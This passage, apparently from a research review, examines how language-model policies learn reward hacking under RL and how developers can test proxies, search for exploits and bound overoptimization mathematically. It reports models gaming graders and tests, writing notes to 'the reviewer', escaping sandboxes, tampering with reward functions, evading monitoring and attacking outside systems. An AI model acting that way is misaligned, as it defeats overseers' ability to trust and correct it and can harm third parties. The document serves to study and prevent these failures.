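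Exposure predicts the first exploit better than later ones. In the main runs, the policy never exploited anything with a starting exposure below 1.9. But in further runs with only two kinds of exploit, the policy sometimes learned one and then switched to the other, which had a starting exposure between 0.9 and 1.5 but was accepted more often by the judge. Fixing the first exploit may not help for long. In two runs where the team blocked it with a rule, the policy found another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had found the original.

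The exploitation also happened only on hard problems, where the policy rarely found the right answer. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an accepted exploit gets a large boost when most genuine attempts fail.

The study used one small policy, known exploits and artificially high starting rates, so the threshold of 1.9 shouldn't be applied to other runs. Deng and colleagues found that the rest of the training recipe also affects how soon a policy starts hacking. Sampling more responses per prompt and arranging the prompts from easy to hard each made hacking dominant earlier. A better order for the same prompts let them train for almost twice as long before hacking became dominant. A policy may therefore be able to learn an exploit under one recipe but not under another.

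An exploit may do little damage even when training rewards it. Zhang trained one policy on the original tests and another on the extra tests. When both were scored with the extra tests on new problems, the first finished only 0.2 percentage points behind the second. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests also didn't grow over the 400 training steps. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models and short runs. Finding exploits like these gives a developer a reason to repair the tests, but doesn't by itself prove that the proxy is useless.

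### When a search finds nothing

In their simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues also tried swapping words for synonyms and rewriting responses in other styles, such as Shakespearean English. With 50 attempts on each of 128 prompts, neither method found a response that the proxy rated above average and the gold reward rated far below normal. Adv-RM found one for every test prompt. A tester who used only the simpler methods could have reported 6,400 failed attempts against a reward model that was easy to exploit.

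*HERALD* (2026) contains a similar case. It audits a reward for AI agents that search for documents and cite them. An attack that cited invented document IDs failed on all 593 questions, which the paper correctly reports as a success rate below 0.5% rather than zero. But an attack on the same reward that cited real documents the agent had never retrieved succeeded on 4.3% of questions, and on 6.7% when the attacker chose the most effective document. The 0.5% limit therefore applies only to the attack with invented IDs.

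The search should be at least as strong as the planned optimizer if finding no errors is to count as strong evidence. It should start from the same policy, use similar prompts, score at least as many responses and be allowed to move at least as far from the base policy. A search can be more efficient than the optimizer because it can target low-quality responses directly, whereas the optimizer finds them only when they happen to score well. But that advantage depends on a good signal of low quality, and Adv-RM's signal was another fallible reward model.

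### How to report a search

A developer who claims that a search found nothing should therefore put its details next to those of the planned run. For an invented example, the comparison might look like this:

| | Planned training run | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 8-billion-parameter assistant | The same |
| Prompts | 50,000 from users | 2,000 of these |
| Responses scored by the proxy | 5 million | 500,000 |
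| KL penalty (β) | None | 0.02 |
| Responses judged by experts | None | 1,500 |
| Exploits found | Not applicable | 0 |
| Planted flaws found | Not applicable | 17 of 20 |

This search scored a tenth as many responses as the run will, and its KL penalty kept it closer to the base policy. Its failure to find exploits is therefore weak evidence against exploits far from the base policy's usual answers. If a search finds exploits, the developer should also report when it found them, because a search that was still finding new kinds when its budget ran out has probably missed others.

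For proxies that are programs, such as software tests, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means running the program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It advises developers to report the acceptance rate and the coverage along with the false positives. Without them, a result of no false positives could mean that the grader rejects everything or that the fuzzer never tried the inputs that would expose its errors.

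### Testing the search on planted flaws

The last row of the table is the most useful for interpreting a null result. To obtain it, the developer makes 20 copies of the proxy, gives each a different flaw, such as a bonus for a certain phrase, and has people who don't know the flaws run the search on every copy. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the real proxy has a similar flaw. If the search found 17 of the 20 planted flaws, a null result on the real proxy lowers that chance to about 13%. If it found only three, the chance is still about 46%. Twenty copies give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, since finding 17 flaws is compatible with a true rate as low as about 66%.

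Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the activation-based detector that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested. A harder and more realistic test is to run the search on old proxies whose exploits were discovered during earlier training runs, using only what the developer knew before those runs. The preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found would be a good test of Adv-RM, because reward models tend to share that preference.

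Some exploits can't be planted. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that any model asked to support a claim can invent a reference, without anyone adding a loophole. In the study, an AI judge looks up citations on the web, but it can make mistakes or become less reliable as web pages change. In such cases the developer can instead measure the judge's error rate by giving it a mixture of real and invented references, and repeat the test whenever the judge or its sources change.

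## Does a test at the planned optimization strength settle the matter?

A search for exploits may find some that training would never reach and miss others that training would find. The most direct way to learn what training on a proxy produces is to do the planned run as a trial. This full-strength test uses the same starting policy, prompts, optimizer and optimization strength as the real run, so nobody has to assume that results carry over from a benchmark or a weaker optimizer. One trial is still only a sample, because another run with the same setup can turn out differently.

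### How to run the test

The developer fixes the whole recipe, runs it several times with different random seeds, and uses the gold standard to evaluate outputs from regular checkpoints of every run. Saving the outputs from every step, as Deng and colleagues did for their 325 coding runs, lets the developer check when a new exploit began if someone notices it later.

Some of the runs should continue past the planned stopping point. Suppose the point at which runs start hacking follows a bell curve, with an average of 150% of the planned length and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. About 2% of runs would then start hacking before the planned stop, and five test runs that ended there would have an 89% chance of showing no hacking. If the same five runs continued to 150% of the planned length, at least one would have a 97% chance of hacking, and the developer would learn how narrow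 the margin was.

Longer runs, however, aren't exact copies of the planned one. Many recipes, including the one Deng and colleagues used, lower the learning rate over the course of the run. Continuing at the tiny final rate tests little, and stretching the schedule changes the earlier steps too. Longer runs should therefore be done in addition to exact copies of the planned run.

Testing this way can take a lot of compute and human time. In the dataset that Deng and colleagues collected, a run with a 4-billion-parameter policy took about 49 GPU-hours on average. Checking that recipe with five runs, each one and a half times as long, would take about 370 GPU-hours. Human rating can take even more hours. If 20 checks of one run take 780 hours of rating, the same checks on five runs take 3,900.

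Even one full-strength test takes as much compute as the real run. If it goes well, the developer could skip the real run and release the policy from the test, which would need only a held-out evaluation. Repeated full-strength tests make sense mainly when the developer plans to reuse the recipe, or when a failure during the real run would do harm before anyone could stop it.

### What a handful of clean runs can show

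Clean runs limit the rate of hacking in the same way that clean test items limit the rate of exploits. With 95% confidence, the highest rate that R independent clean runs leave open is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/R)

| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible | GPU-hours, at 49 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 49 |
| 5 | 45% | 245 |
| 10 | 26% | 490 |
| 20 | 14% | 980 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,900 |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a recipe that produces a hacking policy in almost half of its runs. Even a million more answers from five policies that never discovered a loophole would provide little evidence about whether a sixth policy would discover one.

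These figures are upper limits, and a best guess would be lower. Someone who initially considered every hacking rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would put the chance of hacking in the next run at 1 in 7 after five clean runs, and at 1 in 22 after 20. Most developers start out knowing more than that about their proxy, and a deliberate search that found nothing would lower the estimate further.

The gold scores also contain more information than a count of passes. If all the runs belong to one group and five of them gain between 10 and 12 points, a sixth that loses 5 would be surprising. But if a policy either discovers a loophole or doesn't, the hacked runs form a separate group, and close agreement among the clean runs is no evidence of how common hacked runs are.

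### Do results carry over from smaller policies?

The obvious way to do more runs with the same compute is to use a smaller policy. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that the results would carry over to a larger one. In both of the policy sizes they tested, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This surprised them, because they had thought a larger policy might overoptimize sooner. They suggested that a larger policy may be a more accurate starting point without putting more pressure on the reward model, but cautioned that two sizes were too few to rule out a trend.

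Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found much less reassuring results when they built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained policies of different sizes on them. Policy size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The true reward fell as policies grew with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those five it fell abruptly, at a size where the policy's behavior changed qualitatively.

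One of the four was a traffic task like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, where rewarding average speed led self-driving cars to block the on-ramps. The smaller policies steered a self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Only policies above a certain size left the car standing on the ramp. A developer who had tested only the smaller policies would have seen a proxy that worked, with no downward trend to extrapolate.

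Factors other than size also mattered. True reward fell when Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy control its acceleration more finely, and fell slightly when they gave the pandemic policy more accurate information about infections. A small-scale test can therefore be too weak because its policy has coarser controls or less accurate information than the real one will have. However, four of the nine proxies caused no such decline. One rewarded a game-playing policy for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger policies, which flew better, also scored more points.

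Newer experiments with language models give mixed results on the effect of model size. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a threshold in model size, with a rate of 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. Raychev and colleagues found that the effect of size depended on the judge. The largest policy peaked well before the smaller ones with a thinking judge, but with an answer-only judge of the same size it didn't peak until step 450, late in the run.

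*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests of the same software shrank as general ability rose, rather than widening past a threshold. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap never reached zero, even for the strongest models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey by Rogero (2026), describes the overall evidence as mixed. Two of the studies it covers found that more capable models generally hack more, but each found an exception for one company's models.

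These results are compatible if greater capability has two effects. A more capable policy can do the real task more often, so it gains less from an exploit, but it can also find exploits that a weaker policy could not. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the proxy. A test with a small policy may therefore overstate or understate the risk for a more capable one. Understating it is more dangerous, since a developer who sees a failure will usually investigate.

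### A test policy that learned to hack too slowly

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* illustrates how a test policy can make a flawed proxy look safe. To study how reward hacking develops, the research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Each kind had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker served as the gold standard. The group then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, against the flawed checkers.

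The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, even after the team tried different settings, mixtures of exploits and several attempts per problem. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that a flawed checker accepted. Someone unaware of the planted exploits might have concluded from these runs that the checkers were adequate.

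To see whether other models would behave differently, EleutherAI fine-tuned several on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find exploits, each finding about 35% of them when prompted to. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did in fewer than 5%.

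The models in this comparison learned by imitating examples, and EleutherAI had not yet shown that GPT-OSS learns to hack faster under reinforcement learning. Qwen 3 models are also not always slow to hack. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, Qwen 3 models with only 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned to replace the function meant to test their programs. So the slow learning EleutherAI saw depended on the combination of model, exploits and training.

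As an easy safeguard, evaluators can ask the test policy to look for exploits before they trust a clean run. If it finds many, the clean run shows only that this policy rarely looked, and a different policy may look more often. If it finds none, it may be too weak for its results to be evidence about a stronger policy.

### Short tests and tasks of the wrong difficulty

Shortening the run also saves money, but it can hide rare exploits. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes training runs that secretly rewarded Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 48% and still rising when the run ended at step 100. A 20-step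 test would probably have shown little sign of either "copper" or "Tuesday".

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to write a short text that followed a list of rules. The hidden reward had the most influence when the policy had little left to learn from the visible one. The hidden word, "silver", appeared in half of the outputs after 38 steps when the policy earned the visible reward only by following every rule, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when the visible reward depended only on the easiest rule, which the policy always followed, and 77 steps when seven rules each earned partial credit, so that the policy could keep improving.

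A test on a small policy can differ from one on a large policy even when the prompts are the same, because difficulty depends on the policy as well as the prompt. Problems that give a large policy plenty to learn may be too hard for a small one, which then drifts toward exploits that the large policy would not have learned. When the problems are moderately hard for the small policy but trivial for the large one, the large policy can be the one that drifts toward exploits.

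Even within one experiment, a small model can be an excellent guide to when a larger one will start hacking in some settings and a poor guide in others. With no special instructions, hacking took off at step 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model and step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter one. When the prompt told the models they could optimize for any scoring pattern, hacking took off at step 51 in the smaller model but didn't take off within 100 steps in the larger one. Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each setting, so chance may account for some of these differences.

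### Using small runs to simulate large ones

Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs with the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, which took about 133 GPU-hours. They then used it to predict runs with the 4-billion-parameter policy from that policy's own starting rates of correct and hacked answers. Comparing eight recipes with five real runs each would take about 1,960 GPU-hours. The simulator's ranking of the recipes also matched their order in held-out runs more closely, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the ranking from five real runs of each.

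The 133 hours don't include the time spent measuring the starting rates, for which the team sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in all. The simulator covers only known exploits, so it can't replace a full-strength test. It can help a developer who knows about a loophole but can't close it choose the safest of several recipes.

### Flaws that appeared in real training runs

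Developers sometimes discover a flaw only during the real training run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments (the tasks and their graders) and resumed training.

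The habit of writing notes to the reviewer began in environments whose prompts included a reviewer, then spread to the others. Testing each environment separately might not have revealed this spread, just as OpenAI's separate tests of the changes in its GPT-4o update didn't reveal their combined effect. A full-strength test therefore has to use the complete mixture of tasks and rewards.

Anthropic was already reviewing all its environments automatically before and during training, but by spring 2026 it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mixture for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A company that changes its environments this quickly can't rely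 on last month's full-strength test, because that test used a different mixture.

Some flaws take longer than one run to become obvious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. No evaluation failed and no training metric jumped. According to Rogero's summary of the explanation, a reward model for a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The trained models then mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train new models. Judges who compare individual answers have little reason to mark one down for mentioning a goblin, so a gold evaluation at every checkpoint could have missed the pattern. Counting how often words and phrases occur before and after training would have been a better check.

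Hackable environments can have worse effects than harmless goblins. To find out how much worse, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attack other systems. It had behaved much better before this training. Rogero describes a similar result from a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which models that learned to hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

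The gold evaluation in a full-strength test should therefore cover more than the training tasks, because a policy might still write good programs while becoming dangerous elsewhere. Even a broad evaluation may miss this. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a security challenge with no permitted solution.

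### Retraining the proxy as the policy changes

A developer can train the policy for a while, collect fresh judgments of its outputs, retrain the proxy on them and continue. Each version of the proxy then needs to be adequate only until the next round, rather than for the whole run.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this would help. If training covers a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal rounds, each round covers d/k, and the total gold gain is

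k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is β d log k more than a single round would give. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.4, at a distance of about 2.7. Covering the same distance would give a gain of 2.3 in two rounds, 3.2 in four, and 4.2 in eight.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since the predicted gain grows without limit as k rises and the fitted curve is known to be wrong at very short distances. Gao and colleagues also note that extra rounds leave the α term unchanged and so don't reduce the ordinary losses from noise in the proxy.

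*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this idea over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxies had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied 1,000 fresh preference labels per round. In the first round, gold reward turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the base policy.

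The best method trained each new proxy on all the labels collected so far, so either more data or fresher data could explain the improvement in later proxies. Proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first-round proxy, so fresh labels helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Most of the benefit came by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

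Restarting from the base policy worked better than continuing from the latest one. Policies that had overoptimized in an early round were hard to repair, and with the simplest way of continuing, the average gold reward never got above zero in the last two rounds. The formula assumes that each round starts where the previous one ended, so it doesn't fit the restarting method that worked better. These results are also a reason to keep old checkpoints, as Anthropic did, rather than rely on a better proxy to repair an overoptimized policy.

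The length of a round matters too. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word typically went from appearing in almost no outputs to appearing in about half within roughly 20 steps. A developer who collects new labels every 100 steps could spend most of a round reinforcing an exploit. The new labels also have to be correct. In the four-round experiment they came from the gold standard, but human raters who fall for a persuasive wrong answer will train the new proxy to reward it again.

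### Why low stakes make retraining enough

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave a general argument for this approach in a 2021 essay, *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. A policy's mistakes on new inputs are then acceptable, as long as people notice them and training corrects the policy before they add up. Developers need good feedback, but they don't need to guarantee the policy's behavior on every input in advance.

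The cost of a failure is roughly

decisions per day × share that go wrong × days until correction × cost of each error

Suppose a tool summarizes 10,000 meetings a day, and a flaw in its proxy makes it leave out an important decision in 5% of them. Each omission wastes five minutes of somebody's time, and the developer takes a week to notice the problem and retrain. That makes 3,500 bad summaries and about 290 hours of wasted time. The human ratings for five full-strength test runs would have taken 3,900 hours, so fixing the problem afterward takes up much less of people's time than trying to rule it out beforehand.

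The argument holds only if the developer corrects flaws. A flaw that users like, or that raters can't see, may persist for months, and the harm grows each day. Repairs also have to last, because if every new proxy introduces another flaw of the same size, the developer spends the 290 hours again each time.

The argument fails, however, when a single error is irreversible, even if correction works perfectly. Suppose the medical assistant that recommends a lethal dose once in 10,000 answers gives 10,000 answers a day. If the developer takes a week to notice and retrain it, the assistant will have recommended about seven lethal doses, and retraining can only prevent later ones. Even with a one-day delay, it would recommend about one lethal dose before being retrained.

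When a policy acts on computer systems, its errors can also interfere with correction. In simulation, the model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments would tamper with its own reward function and get around monitoring. Rogero recounts a case outside simulation in which OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months during training before a crash revealed the exploit. OpenAI patched the system and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use it to communicate. Soon afterward they reached the internet and attacked outside companies.

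If a policy can affect other people's systems, a full-strength test needs the same containment as the real run, since the test policy can do the same damage. Rolling back a checkpoint undoes what the policy has learned, but doesn't repair damage to those systems.

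## Can mathematical guarantees cover what testing leaves out?

A full-strength test shows only what happened in the runs a developer tried, but a theorem can also cover untried runs because it applies to every policy that meets its conditions. It can't cover all policies, since Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful proxy is almost never safe for all of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a similar impossibility for learned models of the environment. In that setting, even restricting the choice to a finite set of policies isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem.

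Every positive result therefore depends on a limit on how far the optimizer can go and an assumption about untested responses. Developers can often enforce the limit, but the assumption is usually harder to check.

### A lower bound on the true gain

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a theorem that converts the correlation between proxy and gold rewards into a minimum gain. If r is that correlation on the base policy's responses, then for any new policy

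gold gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's responses, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² increases much more when a few responses become far more likely.

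The theorem follows from splitting the standardized proxy reward into r times the standardized gold reward plus a remainder. The remainder, which the gold reward doesn't explain, has variance 1 − r² on the base policy's responses. A new policy can raise the average remainder by favoring responses where it is large, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from a higher gold reward.

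For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table applies to proxy scores that follow a standard normal distribution. Its last two columns give the actual gold gain if the gold reward and the proxy's error are also normally distributed, as in the model that Gao and colleagues used.

| n | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed gold gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gold gain, r = 0.6 | Bell-curve gold gain, r = 0.9 | Bell-curve gold gain, r = 0.6 |
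|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | +0.59 | +0.20 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.3 | +0.71 | −0.04 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | +0.66 | −0.65 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | −0.10 | −3.55 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

A negative guarantee means the theorem hasn't certified the policy, not that the policy is harmful. With r = 0.6 and n = 64, the guarantee is −3.55, but in the bell-curve model the gold reward rises by 1.41. The guarantee is lower because the theorem has to hold for every proxy with that correlation, including one whose errors all fall on the responses that best-of-n favors.

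For any r below 1, the bound eventually stops guaranteeing any gain, because √χ² grows roughly with the square root of n while the proxy gain grows much more slowly. In the bell-curve model, r = 0.9 corresponds to a ranking accuracy of about 86%, and r = 0.6 to about 70%, which is typical of the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on assistant conversations. Even r = 0.99, or about 95% accuracy, guarantees a gain of only 0.09 at n = 1,000.

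### Checking the correlation

The theorem requires that the new policy never gives a response the base policy couldn't give. Best-of-n meets this condition automatically, and its χ² is known, so the developer only has to estimate r from gold labels on the base policy's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a reward model whose mean squared error is at most a tenth of the gold reward's variance has an r of at least 0.9.

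The developer should measure the correlation among responses to the same prompt, because best-of-n selects only among those responses. If some prompts get high scores from both rewards whatever the response, they will raise the correlation across all prompts. Combining that higher correlation with the gains in the table would overstate the guarantee.

Rare errors are a more serious problem. Suppose the proxy matches the gold reward perfectly, except that it overrates the top 1 in 100,000 responses by 10 standard deviations. A sample of 3,000 responses has a 97% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the developer would estimate r as 1 and conclude that the gold gain equals the proxy gain for every n. The theorem is correct, but the estimate is wrong, because the real r is about 0.9995. At n = 60,000, using the real r lowers the guarantee from +4.3 to −1.2, and the actual gold gain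 is about −0.2.

### Reinforcement learning and agents

Reinforcement learning has no simple formula for χ², but χ² is always at least e^KL − 1. A run that ends with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy therefore has a χ² of at least 22,000. With r = 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by 65 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain.

A policy with lower KL divergence can also be harder to certify. With a bell-curve proxy, the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty can match best-of-16's proxy gain of 1.77 with a KL divergence of 1.56 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. But its χ² is 21.6 instead of 7.3, because it makes a few top-scoring responses far more likely. With r = 0.9, its guarantee is −0.29, compared with +0.66 for best-of-16.

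Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing χ² instead of KL. For agents that take many steps, they also recommend comparing the situations that the two policies reach, not just their actions in each situation. In their insulin simulator, a policy can stay close to the base policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that a very broad class of penalties based only on action differences can't guarantee that the true reward won't fall. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but the difference matters for agents that use tools.

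In simulation, the χ² penalty captured 84% of the achievable gain in traffic control, 11% in pandemic policy and 86% in insulin dosing, more than the usual KL penalty did in each task. In the language model task, GPT-4o mini preferred the policies trained with the χ² penalty to the base policy 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because the policy in one run hacked the reward.

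These results are good evidence for the penalty, but they don't show that the theorem had certified the policies. The team reported each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't measure so freely. They discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end to keep the χ² estimates stable. This tends to underestimate χ², so a guarantee calculated the same way would be too optimistic. They also prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are tasks where a policy could improve on both rewards but the guarantee never rises above zero.

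*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this approach by training a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This protects against more kinds of error than training on one proxy, but the developer still has to decide how strong a correlation to assume.

### How far a policy may fall short of the best

Laidlaw's theorem compares a policy with the base policy, while Huang and colleagues compare it with a better policy that the developer would like to match. They show that any method will, in some cases, fall short of that better policy by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, and the coverage coefficient C is 1 plus the better policy's χ² divergence from the base policy.

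If only one response is excellent and the base policy gives it once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000. The proxy's typical error must then be at most 0.013 to keep the unavoidable shortfall below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the base policy gives the excellent response once in 20 tries, the typical error can be as high as 0.09. Improving the base policy can therefore help as much as improving the proxy.

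Best-of-n can achieve the best possible guarantee only if the developer tunes n and no response is too many times more likely under the better policy than under the base policy. Huang and colleagues' alternative algorithm needs only a limit on the average of this ratio, though the developer still has to set the strength of its penalty. Gold labels on the base policy's responses give an estimate of ε², but it is as unreliable for rare errors as the estimate of r. The labels also give a rough idea of C by showing how often the base policy produces excellent answers.

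The proxy's own win rate cannot replace any of this evidence. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that, according to the proxy, best-of-n beats the base policy n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% at n = 16. That rate is the same whether the proxy is excellent or useless, and in the worst case the shortfall in true reward grows with the square root of n.

### Errors with heavy tails

A correlation or an average error summarizes all of a proxy's errors in one number. Kwa and colleagues instead look at how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A distribution has a light tail if this probability eventually falls at least exponentially fast, as in a bell curve, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly, as with large fortunes or stock market losses.

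If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies provably gain arbitrarily large amounts of proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy raises this chance to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy reward rises by more than 10 for every t in the table, while the KL divergence shrinks as t grows. The last column shows the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence, √(2 × KL), if the proxy reward followed a standard normal distribution.

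| Score t | Chance of scoring above t, before → after | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | Largest bell-curve gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion → 1% | 0.15 | over 10 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion → 0.1% | 0.02 | over 10 | 0.20 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 → 0.001% | 0.0003 | over 10 | 0.02 |

If the gold reward has a light tail, such a small KL divergence can hardly change it. The policy then gets a very high proxy score but is only about as good as the base policy, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the gold reward has a heavy lower tail, because a few responses could do almost unlimited damage, then by the same mathematics a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy can do great harm.

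The theorem shows only that these policies exist. No training run would sample a response that has a probability of 1 in 10^18, so reinforcement learning might never find the policy in the last row.

Light-tailed errors are much safer if they are also independent of the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in that case, if the gold reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty gains gold reward without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

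Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose gold rewards follow a standard bell curve, and the proxy is exact except on middling responses, those within one standard deviation of the average. On these it has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. But an extremely high proxy score almost always belongs to a middling response with lucky noise, so however hard the developer selects on the proxy, the average gold reward ends up near 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0. It is 1, because a slightly better response needs slightly less luck, but their conclusion still holds.)

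Independence probably fails in practice too. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under optimization, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the gold reward, but acknowledge that the reward models in Gao's experiments may have had heavier tails.

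### Why the tail is hard to measure

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used one of the models, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B Chat. Most of the scores looked roughly like a bell curve, but the results for Starling on random sequences were ambiguous.

Samples like these provide little evidence about the tail because, like a fixed test set, they rarely reach it. The team used an automated text search to look further and found no enormous scores, but the search wasn't exhaustive. They measured the tail of the proxy score rather than the tail of the error, because measuring the error also requires gold scores. A light-tailed proxy usually has light-tailed errors, but there are exceptions.

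A developer can avoid part of the problem by capping the reward, so that no response can score a million. This does little harm when extreme scores have no real meaning, but it is riskier when they do. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one if both were beyond the cap. Capping also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization, since a padded answer can outscore a better one without an extreme score.

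Another option is a stricter limit on the policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large probability ratios. The version of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting it also limits the reward a policy can gain, even with some heavy tails, provided the chance of a score beyond t falls at least as fast as

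e^(−(t/s)^θ)

for some scale s and exponent θ. Under best-of-n, the average winning score then grows no faster than a constant times (log n)^(1/θ). At n = 1,000, that expression is 2.6 for θ = 2, which is the bell-curve case, and 48 for θ = ½. The condition excludes the 1/t³ tail in the table, which falls too slowly for any θ.

In the experiments, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL penalties did. The theorem rules out runaway proxy scores, but it doesn't guarantee any gain in gold reward, and the developer still has to choose θ for a tail they can't observe.

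### How much optimization the preference data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how the KL budget should depend on the amount of data used to train the proxy. In their model, the gold reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no policy can gain more on average than

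σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K applies even to someone who knows the gold reward perfectly, since K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The limit from M applies because nobody knows anything about the responses that weren't compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a policy can't do better than picking the best of roughly 2pM suitable ones.

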